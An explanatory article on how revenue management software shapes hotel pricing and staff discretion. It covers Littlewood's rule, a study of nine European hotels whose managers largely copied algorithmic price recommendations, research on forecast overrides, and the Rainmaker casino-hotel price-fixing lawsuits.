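# How AI Reduces Human Discretion in Critical Hotel Decisions

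## Who decides in a hotel, and how software takes part

Hotels and lodging platforms use software to set room prices, screen guests, allocate rooms, impose charges and assign staff. Managers and front-desk employees used to do this work using their own judgement, and in many hotels they still do. The software is often called artificial intelligence (AI), a label that covers anything from a simple statistical forecast to a machine-learning model whose workings the hotel's managers cannot inspect. How much it reduces human judgement depends on what a person can still do before the software's output affects a guest or an employee.

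### The decisions and the people who make them

A revenue manager decides what each type of room will cost on each future night, when to stop offering discounts, whether to require a minimum stay, and how many reservations to accept beyond the number of rooms, since some guests never arrive. In a small hotel, the owner makes these decisions. Skift (2019), a travel-industry news and research company, reported that spreadsheets, rules of thumb and gut feeling were still prominent in room pricing.

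Front-desk clerks deal with guests in person. They decide which room someone gets, whether a family may check in at ten in the morning, whether to accept a guest whose card fails, and whether to waive a cancellation fee after a death in the family. They refer problems they cannot settle to the duty manager, who runs the whole building for a shift. These include problems such as a disputed damage charge, a guest who frightens other guests, or someone arriving with a reservation when the hotel is full. Housekeeping supervisors divide the rooms among the attendants, set the order of cleaning, and judge when someone has too much work.

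Most of these decisions matter little, such as whether a guest gets a room on the fourth floor or the sixth. A decision is critical if it can deprive someone of lodging, a substantial sum, safety or work, or if it is hard to undo in time. Turning a guest away at eleven at night is critical because it denies them lodging, and a refund the following week does not give back the night. A large damage charge is critical because of the sum, and a cut in shifts because of the lost work. Some pricing decisions are also critical. Tripling the rate after a flood may determine whether a family sleeps indoors, whereas adding fifteen euros on an ordinary Tuesday is a commercial matter.

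### Discretion on paper and in practice

Discretion is a person's authority and practical ability to decide a case on its merits, even against a rule or a recommendation. The authority comes from a contract, a job description or a company policy. The ability depends on having time to look at the case, information about it and about the reasons for the software's recommendation, a log-in that permits the change, and no penalty for deviating.

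Staff can have formal permission to make a decision but little practical freedom to make it. Suppose the manual allows a night clerk to waive a no-show fee, but six people are waiting in line, the screen shows the charge without a reason, only the day manager's log-in can reverse it, and every waiver counts against the clerk at the monthly review. The clerk will probably let the fee stand.

Something similar happens higher up. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of Heuristics to Revenue Management Systems Override Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 revenue professionals who all sometimes override their pricing software, replacing its output or the data behind it with their own judgement. One of them, a consultant and co-founder of a software firm, described a performance target that limits the number of overrides, which he disliked but complied with. Another reported a company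 policy that encourages staff to correct only the system's input data and leave its prices alone. Two interviewees are too few to show how common such rules are, but both may still override the software and have a reason to do so less often than their judgement would suggest.

Staff may also lack the knowledge to use these systems well. Brian Berry, then a regional revenue director at Starwood Hotels, said in Reuters Events' *Ability to override RM system's output is an important feature* (2008) that revenue managers tended either to feel intimidated by the system's complexity or to interfere too eagerly. He warned that a user who misunderstands the model can do more harm than good. The problem remains with newer tools, which require staff to spend more time spotting anomalies, such as a sudden dip in demand. According to Skift's *Why Hotels Envy Airlines When It Comes to Managing Revenue*,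 hotels too small to employ a revenue manager may lack the training to do this.

The adherence rate, a popular statistic, is the share of software recommendations that staff put into effect unchanged. It is hard to interpret because a high rate may mean that the recommendations are good or that staff have no time to disagree with them.

### Four arrangements

Software can take part in a decision in four ways, which differ in what a person has to do before the output takes effect.

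| Arrangement | What the person does | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs | Reads the data and makes the decision | A screen lists competitors' rates for Saturday, and the manager picks a rate |
| Software recommends | Accepts, changes or rejects a proposed decision | The system proposes 180 euros instead of 150, and nothing changes until the manager agrees |
| Software acts unless stopped | Watches, and steps in where needed | New rates go out to booking sites at six in the evening unless the manager holds them back |
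| Software acts alone | Sets limits in advance and does not see the individual case | Rates move all night between a floor of 90 euros and a ceiling of 250 |

In Insider.gr's *Το νέο πλεονέκτημα των ξενοδοχείων* ("The new advantage of hotels"), Wyndham, a large hotel franchisor, describes a platform that checks competitors' prices several times a day, an example of software that informs. A manager who only reads these prices still makes the whole decision, though the choice of which competitors to show already influences it a little.

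The last two rows are forms of delegation because the output takes effect without anyone's approval. The floor and ceiling in the last row are guardrails, limits that people set in advance and within which the software may act alone. With guardrails, people still control the range of outcomes but no longer decide each case. For example, the manager who set the 250-euro limit in March did not know who would ask for a room in October.

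In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotization in Tourism and Hospitality*, Ivanov and Umbrello (2021) use a three-part version of the same scale. With a human "in the loop", the system recommends an action, such as a price change, and the human implements it. With a human "on the loop", the system decides and implements, and humans can always override it. With a human "off the loop", humans have no control. But even with a human "on the loop", an override is possible at three in the morning only if somebody is awake, has noticed the price and can change it before a guest books.

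A product's name doesn't show how much a hotel lets it decide. The same system can recommend prices for New Year's Eve and set them without review for a quiet week in February. Practice can also drift from the settings. A manager who approves 400 proposed prices with one click has in effect delegated the decision, even though the system is formally only making recommendations.

### How a revenue management system works

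A revenue management system (RMS) is software that forecasts demand for rooms and recommends or sets prices and availability. It starts with the hotel's records of reservations for each future night, how quickly they came in, what earlier guests paid and how many cancelled. These records are usually kept in the property management system, the hotel's central register of rooms, guests and bills. Many hotels also add competitors' published rates and a calendar of local events.

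The RMS uses these data to forecast how many guests will want a room on a given night, usually by type of customer, because business travellers, holidaymakers and groups book at different times and pay different rates. A useful forecast gives a range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. The optimisation step then weighs a booking now against the chance of a better-paying one later. It produces either a price or an availability control, such as closing a discount for the night or requiring a two-night stay. A channel manager, a program that updates rates and availability on many booking sites at once, can then distribute the result. New reservations are added to the records, and the calculation starts again.

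People can change the data a pricing system uses (an input override), for instance by telling it about a concert, or replace the price it produces (an output override). Some of the professionals Mohammed and Denizci Guillet interviewed preferred input overrides because the system can learn from them but not from a replaced price.

Many errors also begin in the data, and people often cause them. Ivanov and Umbrello give the examples of a pricing system trained only on weekday prices and a list of competitors that includes hotels guests would never see as alternatives. Bookings with the wrong customer label also produce misleading forecasts. Berry told Reuters Events that these systems are "really just very expensive calculators", which is dated as a description of the technology but still a fair warning about the data put into them.

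### A worked example: Littlewood's rule

The optimisation step is easiest to understand in its oldest form, which Ken Littlewood, an analyst at the British airline BOAC, published in 1972 for aircraft seats. It applies unchanged to hotel rooms. For example, a hotel might sell the same room at a discount rate of 100 euros and a full rate of 160. Discount guests book early, full-rate guests book late, and a guest who finds the discount closed goes elsewhere. The hotel must decide how many rooms to hold back for the full-rate guests.

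A hotel can make this choice one room at a time. Selling a room at the discount brings in a certain 100 euros. Holding it back brings in, on average, 160 euros times the chance that full-rate demand reaches that room. Holding it back therefore earns more on average when that chance is greater than 100/160, or 62.5 percent.

Suppose that full-rate demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 rooms and a standard deviation of 10. The chance that demand exceeds 30 rooms is about 84 percent, so the expected value of holding the 30th room for a full-rate guest is about 135 euros. For the 40th room, the chance is 50 percent and the expected value is 80 euros, which is less than a discount guest would pay. The expected value equals the discount rate at 36.8 rooms. The hotel therefore protects about 37 rooms for full-rate guests and, if it has 100 in all, offers 63 at the discount.

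In general form, with p_d for the discount rate, p_f for the full rate and F_f(y) for the probability that full-rate demand is at most y, the protection level y* satisfies

1 − F_f(y*) = p_d / p_f

up to the capacity C of the hotel. Teaching slides from the University of Padua derive this by asking what happens to expected revenue when the seller raises the limit on discount bookings by one, to b. The change is

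(1 − F_d(b − 1)) × [p_d − p_f × (1 − F_f(C − b))]

where F_d is the same kind of probability for discount demand. The first factor is the chance that a discount customer turns up for the extra room. It is never negative, so it cannot turn a gain into a loss, and only the bracket matters. This has a consequence that surprises many people: the number of protected rooms does not depend on how many discount guests the hotel expects. With 70 bargain hunters or 500, it holds back the same 37 rooms.

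Seoul National University course slides reach the same answer by comparing two mistakes. A protected room that stays empty costs the hotel the discount rate it could have charged, here 100 euros. A room sold too cheaply costs it the difference between the two rates, here 60 euros. At the right protection level, the probability that full-rate demand does not exceed the number of protected rooms is 60/(60 + 100), or 37.5 percent, which again gives 36.8 rooms. In the slides' own example, a Hyatt hotel with 118 rooms to sell and average full-rate demand of 27.3 rooms protects 24 rooms.

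The result depends on the forecast. Suppose a congress has just moved to another city, and expected full-rate demand falls from 40 rooms to 25. The hotel should now protect 22 rooms. If the manager knows about the move but the RMS forecast has not been updated, the system holds back 15 rooms too many, at a cost of up to 1,500 euros for one night. Unlike Littlewood's two-rate case, commercial systems handle many rates, stays of several nights and guests who switch between offers, but they depend on the forecast in the same way. Littlewood's formula also has no term for who the guest is or why she needs the room.

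### Why hotels automate, and why they keep people involved

The case for automation starts with volume. A hotel with five room types and four kinds of rate that sells a year ahead has 7,300 prices to maintain, and any of them may need to change when a competitor changes its prices or a group cancels. Nobody reviews that many prices by hand every day, but software can do it within minutes. It also treats identical cases identically, which a tired manager may not. Human discretion can also have little to recommend it. A survey respondent quoted by Skift (2017) saw general managers overrule their own revenue managers with formulas such as last year's numbers plus 2 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in European Hotels* (Schegg, 2025) found that time savings were by far the most common benefit surveyed hoteliers saw in AI, at 76 percent, although the question covered AI in general and not pricing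 alone.

People add knowledge that has not reached the data. The manager who heard about the congress is one example, and a much larger one is the pandemic, which made years of booking history nearly useless for forecasting. People also add compassion. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet recall that during the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch, Air New Zealand's pricing algorithm responded to a surge in demand, whose cause a person would have known, by raising regional fares from the usual range of about 89 to 102 US dollars to about 534. People can also handle exceptions that no rule covers, such as a guest whose flight home no longer exists. But human judgment is not right by default, and Mohammed and Denizci Guillet also found that overconfidence in overriding the software was associated with weaker hotel performance.

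A hotel that weighs these reasons will mostly consider its own revenue and guests, but Ivanov and Umbrello argue for considering more groups. Their ethical framework counts developers, hotel staff, managers and tourists as direct stakeholders, because they design the technology, use it or feel its effects directly. Indirect stakeholders include competitors, booking intermediaries, local residents and public authorities. The framework also takes in the surrounding legal, economic and cultural environment. A single automated price affects many of these stakeholders, since the guest pays it, a booking site earns commission on it, and a nearby hotel may respond to it.

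The framework is useful because it shows how many people can share in one decision. A developer chooses the model and a manager chooses the guardrails, but a clerk who chose neither has to explain the rate to an angry guest. Ivanov and Umbrello note that managers do not always have complete control over decisions they have handed to AI, and that hotels have almost no control over the choices of the engineers who built it. They recommend involving all these groups in designing the systems and monitoring the systems for as long as they are in use. They also point out that refusing to automate has ethical drawbacks, since it keeps employees on dull or dangerous tasks. But their article is conceptual and has no data. It identifies whose interests are at stake but does not rank those interests when they conflict. It also does not settle who should compensate a guest for an error, which the law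 decides in some cases.

### How many hotels use these systems

Fewer European hotels use dedicated pricing software than the attention to AI might suggest. HES-SO Valais-Wallis, a Swiss university of applied sciences, surveyed about 1,500 hotels in six countries in early 2025. According to Hospitality Net's *European Hospitality*, four in ten had a formal revenue management strategy. Of these, 44 percent used a dedicated revenue management system (RMS), while a third still relied on Excel. RMS users were therefore about 18 percent of all the hotels, if those without a strategy have no RMS either. The share using AI for pricing was similar. Schegg reports from the same survey that 41 percent of hotels used some form of AI and that 42 percent of those used dynamic pricing tools, or roughly 17 percent of the total. The sample leans heavily towards small businesses, as 82 percent of the hotels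 are independent and the median hotel has 31 rooms. Nearly a third of the responses came from Greece.

Worldwide figures are older and depend on which tools are counted. Skift (2021) estimated that 28 percent of hotels used revenue management tools, or 10 percent excluding a limited free tool from Expedia, the online travel company. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet repeat a figure of "less than 15%" from a 2025 secondary source, but the same number appeared in sponsored content published by Skift (2016), so it is a poor guide to current use.

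Counting hotels also understates how often guests see these prices, because large hotels adopted the systems first. Skift (2019) estimated that the 16.3 percent of hotels using revenue management technology held 32.9 percent of the world's hotel rooms and took in 44.7 percent of room revenue.

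## Nine European hotels: managers and price recommendations

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023; accepted by *Management Science*) compared an algorithm's recommended room prices at nine hotels with the prices managers set. The managers had full authority over prices, since no recommendation took effect until they accepted it. They seldom changed prices, and when they did, they mostly copied the recommendation. The paper concludes that the hotels would have priced better if the software had set the prices alone.

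### The hotels and the pricing screen

The data come from a European company that provides revenue management to hundreds of independent hotels. They cover about 14 months and include some 60,000 bookings and nearly 6 million daily observations, each showing the recommended and actual price of a room for one arrival date. Eight of the hotels are in resorts and one is in a city. They are family businesses with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spend only a small part of the week on pricing. All nine had used the company's system for a long time. None was next to another client of the company, which reduces the risk that the algorithm was in effect coordinating prices between neighbours.

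The algorithm uses the hotel's bookings, competitors' prices, the weather, local events, public holidays and the hotel's reputation. The hotel pays the company a fixed fee. The company advertises its clients' revenue gains, so it has good reason to want each hotel to earn more, which appears to be what the manager wants too.

Each day the manager decides whether to log in. The dashboard shows the current price and the recommended price of each room. Accepting a whole set of recommendations takes one click, but a manager who prefers a different price has to open another screen and type in each price. Managers changed about 118 prices on average on days when they accepted every recommendation for at least one full week of arrivals, compared with about 73 on other days when they changed any prices.

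Managers also fitted pricing around their other work. One manager made 47 percent of all price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. The algorithm's recommendations had no such weekly pattern, so one made on a Wednesday could wait six days for someone to look at it.

### What the managers did

On average, managers changed the price of a given room and date once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed once every seven days. The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1 percent if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and over 11 percent if it had moved by more than 10 percent.

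When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84 percent of cases, and in 95 percent when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent. These figures come from the paper's main sample, which includes only cases where the old price had matched the recommendation. That sample holds about a third of the observations and 58 percent of the price changes. In the full data, managers copied the recommendation in 66.5 percent of price changes, and the rate at individual hotels ranged from about 50 to 93 percent.

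When managers set prices by hand, they followed the recommendations only in part. For every 1 percent change in the recommended price, they changed their own price by about 0.72 percent. If the algorithm proposed raising a 100-euro room to 110 euros, they would on average choose a little over 107 euros.

In standard economic models of advice, people trust an adviser less as the advice becomes more extreme. The managers did give the advice less than full weight when they set prices by hand, but they were also more likely to copy it outright when it was extreme, and these two habits are hard to explain together.

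### Copying rates and override rates

A high copying rate can coexist with a claim that managers override more than 40 percent of recommendations. Suppose a manager receives 100 recommendations. She copies 57, sets her own price in 11 cases and leaves the old price alone in 32. Copies make up 84 percent of her 68 price changes. Her override rate is 43 percent if ignored recommendations count as overrides, but 11 percent if only the prices she set herself count.

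The choice of denominator matters even more at the nine hotels, where most recommendations expired or changed again before anyone acted on them. The adherence rate, which counts all recommendations, must therefore have been far below 84 percent. The choice of hotels also matters, since at the hotel with the lowest copying rate in the full data, about half of all price changes departed from the recommendation. Any adherence figure, including the 90 percent alleged in the casino-hotel lawsuits, needs an explanation of what it counts and whether doing nothing is a rejection.

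### Why an adviser would exaggerate

Garcia and colleagues explain the managers' behaviour by the demands on their time. The algorithm can change a price without effort, but a manager who does so has less attention for guests, suppliers or staff. The company would therefore like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile, and it can get her attention by recommending a bigger change than its data justify.

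Suppose a room is priced at 100 euros and the algorithm's data point to a best price of 110. Mispricing costs the hotel 10 cents times the square of the error in euros, so an error of 10 euros costs 10 euros and an error of 2 euros costs 40 cents. The manager has a queue at reception, and the time she would need to look at prices is worth 12 euros. If the company recommends 110, she leaves the price alone because changing it would save only 10 euros. If it recommends 112 and she believes it, she expects to save 14.40 euros and accepts. The room is now 2 euros too expensive, which costs the hotel 40 cents instead of 10 euros. The company prefers this outcome because it does not pay for her time, but the manager has spent 12 euros' worth of effort to gain 9.60.

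In the model, a manager with years of experience knows how much the company exaggerates on average, so she reads a recommendation of 112 euros as 110. The company cannot become honest on its own, because if it recommended 110, she would read that as about 108 and be even less likely to act. On a quieter day, clicking takes 5 euros' worth of her time and typing a different price takes another 9. Correcting a 2-euro error is then not worth the typing, so she accepts 112 although she thinks 110 is right, and the guest pays the exaggerated price.

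The company limits how far it will go, because managers often copy its recommendations. In the example, if a manager copied a recommendation of 120, the hotel would be as far from the best price as it was at 100.

In the model itself, the best price change p* has three parts:

p* = x + y + z

The algorithm's data reveal x. The manager learns y when she turns her attention to the price, for instance by remembering that the chef is on leave. She learns z only after further thought, and only then can she set her own price. The company recommends a price change of x/λ, so it exaggerates when λ is below 1. Garcia and colleagues estimate λ at 0.83 for the nine hotels together, so the recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the algorithm's information justified. Their estimates for individual hotels imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7.

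The model's factor is smaller than a simpler calculation would give. Managers mostly bother to type a price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, so the model attributes part of the gap between their prices and the recommended ones to that knowledge. If managers had only been correcting for exaggeration when they moved prices by 0.72 percent for each recommended 1 percent, the factor would be 1/0.72, or about 1.39.

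The model also explains why managers copy extreme recommendations. Only managers with time to spare notice a small recommended change, and they may well type in their own price. A large change also gets the attention of very busy managers, who accept the recommended price with a click.

This evidence for exaggeration is indirect. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the proprietary algorithm, so they inferred the factor from the managers' responses, assuming that the company chooses its exaggeration to maximise the hotel's results. Without that assumption, they found similar but somewhat smaller factors. The recommendations could therefore be too extreme for a reason other than deliberate exaggeration, such as an algorithm that overreacts to noisy data. A wish to push prices in one direction is less likely, because managers responded almost equally to recommended increases and decreases.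 Each extra 1 percent in the recommended change raised the rate of price changes by about 16 percent.

### What full delegation would change

Garcia and colleagues then used the model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm's prices took effect without approval. They measured the mispricing loss, which grows with the square of the difference between the actual price and the best one, and compared it with the loss if nobody ever changed a price. The table gives the reduction in that loss at each hotel.

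| Hotel | Managers decide, cost of their time included | Managers decide, cost of their time ignored | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| C | 1.6% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| D | 1.6% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| E | 1.4% | 3.0% | 23.9% |
| F | 0.4% | 1.0% | 22.6% |
| G | 1.6% | 3.2% | 35.7% |
| H | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| I (city hotel) | 0.6% | 1.7% | 8.0% |

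The paper summarises these results as a reduction in modelled loss of 1 to 2 percent with managers in charge and 4 to 36 percent under full delegation. A hotel that delegates should therefore not expect 36 percent more revenue.

About 80 percent of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often. Another 10 percent comes from honest recommendations, since the company no longer needs to exaggerate to get managers' attention, and the last 10 percent comes from processing information without effort. Delays in changing prices therefore matter more than exaggerated recommendations. At hotel G, full delegation would cut the loss by about 33 percent even if the algorithm kept exaggerating.

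Even so, most of the loss would remain at every hotel, because the algorithm lacks much of the information that determines the best price. Under honest delegation the price change is simply x, and the share of the loss that remains is

(σ_y² + σ_z²) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + σ_z²)

where each σ is the standard deviation of one part of the best price change. At hotel A the three values are about 3.2, 9.2 and 12.6 percent. Their squares are roughly 10, 85 and 159, so the algorithm can account for 10 parts in 254, or 4 percent. Everything else depends on what only the manager can find out.

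The paper puts the algorithm's share of the relevant information at less than 20 percent for the nine hotels together, although its parameter estimates imply about 31 percent. Either way, the managers could in principle price much better than the algorithm. They rarely do, because the gain from improving one price doesn't justify the time needed to gather the information. Without any recommendations, they would reduce the loss by less than half a percent.

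The managers thus had formal discretion but little in practice. Garcia and colleagues draw on an older distinction in economics between formal and real authority, and argue that real authority passes to the algorithm when processing information takes the manager much more effort than it takes the algorithm.

The hotels still had reasons not to delegate. People tolerate errors by machines less than errors by other people, according to research that Garcia and colleagues cite. Garcia and colleagues also point out that responsibility for a bad price usually rests with whoever made the final decision, so a company that only recommends prices largely escapes liability for poor advice. It can also be hard to tell whether poor results come from the advice or from the way the hotel is run. The company therefore benefits when a manager makes the final decision, even if the manager does little to improve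 the price.

### Limits of the estimate

The model infers the best price at each hotel from what managers did, since nobody observed it directly, and the estimated gains from delegation are only as reliable as that inference. With an alternative estimation method, the gains still range from about 3 to 36 percent across the hotels, but the hotels' ranking changes. The gain at hotel D falls from about 17 to 7 percent, while the gain at hotel I rises from 8 to 18 percent. Delegation still beats the existing arrangement, but a hotel owner could not safely use these figures to decide what the software is worth.

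The sample also limits how far the results apply to other hotels. One company supplied all the data, and the managers ran small hotels where pricing was one of many duties. A full-time revenue manager at a large hotel can attend to prices more easily, and in some of the paper's simulations, a manager with enough information and time does better than the algorithm. The paper also does not estimate the effect of a mixed arrangement, in which the software sets routine prices and the manager steps in for a wedding or a road closure. According to the paper, some pricing companies let the algorithm act within a set range and require approval outside it. This could keep some of the manager's knowledge in pricing decisions without asking her to approve every price.

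For anyone interested in more than the hotel's results, the most serious omission is the guest. The model's best price is the one that is best for the hotel, and Garcia and colleagues leave open whether that means revenue, profit, reputation or some mixture. A guest's interests count only as far as they affect the hotel. If demand jumps because a flood has closed the road, a fast price increase reduces the mispricing loss, and a manager who holds the price down out of decency increases it. Garcia and colleagues also consider whether fear of annoying guests is why managers rarely change prices. They think this unlikely, because the estimated cost of typing a price is much higher than that of copying one, and guests cannot tell the difference.

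The paper also suggests that its figures understate the total rise in profits, because rival hotels may benefit when prices respond more closely to the market. Some of the extra profit could come from guests who pay more.

### Whether overrides improve forecasts

Garcia and colleagues examine what happens when managers seldom act. Other research tests whether managers improve matters when they do act, using occupancy forecasts, whose accuracy anyone can check after the night has passed. Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, cites an estimate that reducing forecast error by 20 percent could add 1 percent to the revenue a hotel gains from its RMS.

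Her doctoral thesis at Leiden University consists of three studies. For the first, she collected 2,043 sets of figures from a five-star hotel in the Netherlands for 2011 and 2012, each containing the system's forecast, the revenue manager's forecast and the actual occupancy. The second covers about 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels around the world for nights between March 2014 and April 2017. The third looks more closely at 228,649 adjustments managers at those hotels made to the system's forecasts.

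Koupriouchina applied 17 measures of accuracy to the Dutch hotel's forecasts. Leiden University's *Hotel room rates* (2019), a summary of the thesis, reports that different measures gave contradictory results. Suppose a hotel sells 100 rooms on a Saturday and 10 on a Sunday. The system forecast 90 and 14, and the manager changed these to 97 and 16. Her average error is 4.5 rooms against the system's 7, so by this measure she improved the forecast. But her average percentage error is 31.5 percent against the system's 25, because the two rooms she added for Sunday raised that night's error from 40 to 60 percent. So a hotel may reach opposite conclusions about whether its staff should override the software, depending on which measure it uses.

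With that caution, the larger studies show that forecasts become more accurate as the arrival date approaches, and that late adjustments improve accuracy more than early ones. Larger adjustments also go with larger improvements. This makes sense if managers make big changes when they have real news, such as a cancelled congress, and small ones when a number merely looks wrong. *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of OTexts' general forecasting textbook, likewise lists sporting events, holidays and recent events as things a person can add to a statistical forecast, and warns that adjustments help only under the right conditions.

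Adjustments also improved group forecasts more than transient ones. Group business usually means ten or more rooms a night under a signed agreement, while transient guests book individually. In *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts*, Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz (2023) analysed the 20 million forecasts further and found that more frequent overrides improved accuracy for groups and during special events, but reduced it for transient guests.

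A plausible reason is that a group booking is one large decision, and the manager may have recently spoken to the organiser. She cannot know about the separate decisions of hundreds of individual travellers, but statistical software forecasts their average well. An earlier study by Kimes of about 90 North American hotels, which the thesis reviews, also found that group forecasts were more accurate at hotels that updated them more often in the month before arrival.

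None of this research assigned overrides at random. Managers intervene when they distrust a forecast, which may happen most on nights that are hard to predict. Frequent overrides could therefore coincide with poor accuracy because the overrides did harm, or because those nights were hard to predict anyway. The comparison between groups and individual guests is more persuasive, because a tendency to intervene on difficult nights would not by itself explain why overrides help with one kind of guest and hurt with the other.

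The screen can also change what managers do, regardless of what they know. Schwartz and Cohen (2004), in *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, gave 57 experienced revenue managers the same computer forecasts through four different interfaces. Managers whose computer worked slowly and showed no chart adjusted the forecasts least, by about half as much as a group with a fast computer. The experiment was small and used simulated data, but because the managers had identical forecasts, the differences in their adjustments cannot have come from better information about demand. At the nine hotels, the same managers using the same algorithm might have copied its recommendations less often if typing a price had been as easy as accepting one.

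### Confidence and reference points

Mohammed and Denizci Guillet studied the thinking behind overrides. Of their 20 interviewees, 11 often relied on anchoring, which means giving great weight to a reference point such as last year's rate or a revenue target. The other nine often showed what the researchers call overconfidence, the belief that their own judgement was better than the system's. These nine said they distrusted the system because its algorithms were opaque, and they cited their long experience of the local market. Anchoring tended to go with changes to the system's input data, and overconfidence with direct changes to its prices.

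The researchers then surveyed revenue professionals and analysed the 172 responses from people who override their systems. Anchoring was associated with somewhat better hotel performance (standardised coefficient 0.21) and overconfidence with somewhat worse (−0.15). A coefficient of 1 would mean that performance rises in step with the habit, so both links are weak.

People who anchor rated their overrides as less effective, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The interviews suggest that some of them anchored to comply with company policy or to try out numbers when they were unsure. The good performance may have little to do with their overrides, because a hotel that did well last year has a high reference point and may simply be doing well again.

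The survey supports only cautious conclusions. Respondents rated their own hotels against competitors, although the results were similar with the room rates and occupancy they reported. Almost three quarters worked in five-star hotels, so the findings may not apply to a family hotel with 50 rooms. There is also no record of who turned out to be right, so managers who said they knew their market better than the software may have been overconfident or correct.

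Hotels could find out by keeping better records. Leiden University reports Koupriouchina's advice that revenue managers should log their reasons for overrides, especially large and frequent ones, and that software providers should monitor the effects and report them to users. A manager could then learn, for example, that her overrides are usually right for conferences but usually wrong for ordinary weekends. But if the software requires a written reason for every override and not for accepting a recommendation, disagreeing takes even more effort. A hotel that wants its managers to use their judgement would have to keep the log short, or occasionally ask them to explain an acceptance too.

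## The casino-hotel lawsuits over shared pricing software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued the American company Cendyn Group, which supplies the revenue management system Rainmaker, and casino-hotels that used the system to price their rooms. They accuse the hotels of using it to fix prices. The courts had to consider whether the casino-hotels' power to reject recommended prices shows that each priced its rooms independently. Managers at the nine European hotels had a similar power to reject any recommended price but seldom set their own.

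Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas suit on 15 August 2025. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City suit on 29 July 2026. Neither court examined evidence of what the hotels did, and the allegations remain unproven.

### What the law forbids

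Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US federal law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. A manager who sees a rival charging 200 dollars for Saturday can legally decide alone to charge the same, but the two managers cannot legally agree on that price. According to Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability for Algorithmic Pricing Tools*, *Gibson* confirmed that competitors do not violate section 1 by separately deciding to adopt similar pricing tools.

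Courts are strictest with horizontal agreements, which are made between competitors. Price-fixing by competitors is illegal whatever their reasons. Agreements between a business and its supplier, such as software licences, are vertical. Courts usually judge these by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A hub-and-spoke conspiracy combines vertical and horizontal agreements. A central business, the hub, deals separately with several competitors, the spokes. Suppose a software company signs licences with five hotels. If each hotel only buys the software, there are five vertical agreements and no conspiracy. But if each follows the recommended prices on the understanding that the other four will too, the hotels have a horizontal agreement, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel, even if their managers have never met.

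Guests who suspect such an agreement rarely have a document that proves it, but they can point to parallel conduct, meaning that the competitors behaved alike, together with "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than coincidence. Both lawsuits were at an early stage, when judges assume the alleged facts are true and ask whether they plausibly describe a violation. A suit that passes this test usually moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

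### How Rainmaker allegedly set prices

According to the law firm summary Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), the Atlantic City guests allege that each casino-hotel constantly uploaded non-public data on its current room prices and occupancy to Rainmaker. They say Rainmaker combined this with the same kind of data from competing casino-hotels, calculated "optimal" prices several times a day, and loaded them automatically into each hotel's reservation system. They also say that the hotels accepted about 90 percent of the recommendations, that staff needed a special override to depart from one, and that Cendyn tracked how often each hotel used overrides.

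If the upload worked as the guests say, the hotels had delegated their pricing to the software, whatever they called it, and the 90 percent figure may include many prices that no manager ever looked at.

The private data could matter because published rates show only part of a competitor's position. Suppose two neighbouring hotels both advertise rooms at 180 dollars for a Tuesday in November, but one is nearly full and the other is half empty. A manager who sees only the published rates has to guess whether the neighbour is about to cut its price, whereas software with both hotels' occupancy figures can predict this much better. The Third Circuit reasoned that pricing tools of this kind could let competitors coordinate without communicating and detect within moments when one of them stops cooperating, according to the law firm advisory Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The court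 made no finding about how Rainmaker works.

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the guests also allege that rates rose by 15 to 60 dollars while occupancy fell. This would be odd for a casino-hotel acting alone, because an empty room also means one fewer gambler. Suppose a hotel sells 700 of its 1,000 rooms at 150 dollars. If it cuts the rate to 130 dollars and its rivals keep theirs, it might sell 900. Room revenue would rise from 105,000 to 117,000 dollars, and the 200 extra guests would also spend money in the casino. If the rivals cut their rates as well and no hotel gains guests, its room revenue falls to 91,000 dollars.

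Each hotel therefore has a reason to cut its rate first, and high rates can last only if each expects the others not to cut theirs. According to Morgan Lewis, the court noted that keeping rates up in slow periods departed from the hotels' earlier practice. Higher wages or a shortage of cleaners could also lead hotels to charge more and fill fewer rooms, so the guests will eventually have to show that an agreement is the better explanation.

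### The Las Vegas case

Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) recounts how a federal court in Nevada rejected the Las Vegas guests' two theories in turn. The first, a hub-and-spoke claim, was that the hotels had conspired with one another to charge the prices Cendyn recommended. The second was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, unreasonably restrained trade. The guests appealed both decisions but then abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim, so the Ninth Circuit ruled only on the licences.

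The court found nothing unlawful in the software licences. Arnold & Porter writes that the judges regarded them as ordinary sales contracts, which left each hotel as free to set its prices as before. Morrison Foerster's alert *Algorithmic "Collusion" Theories* (2025) says the missing element was a causal link between the agreements and a restraint of trade. If a hotel buys software, reads its advice and then charges what it likes, the purchase has not restrained its pricing. The court also found that the service helps hotels compete, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

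The guests alleged that each hotel gave Cendyn confidential information and that Cendyn used it to generate recommendations, but they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's information to advise another. The judges said their analysis might have been different if the guests had alleged such sharing, so the ruling does not settle whether hotels may use software that pools their confidential information.

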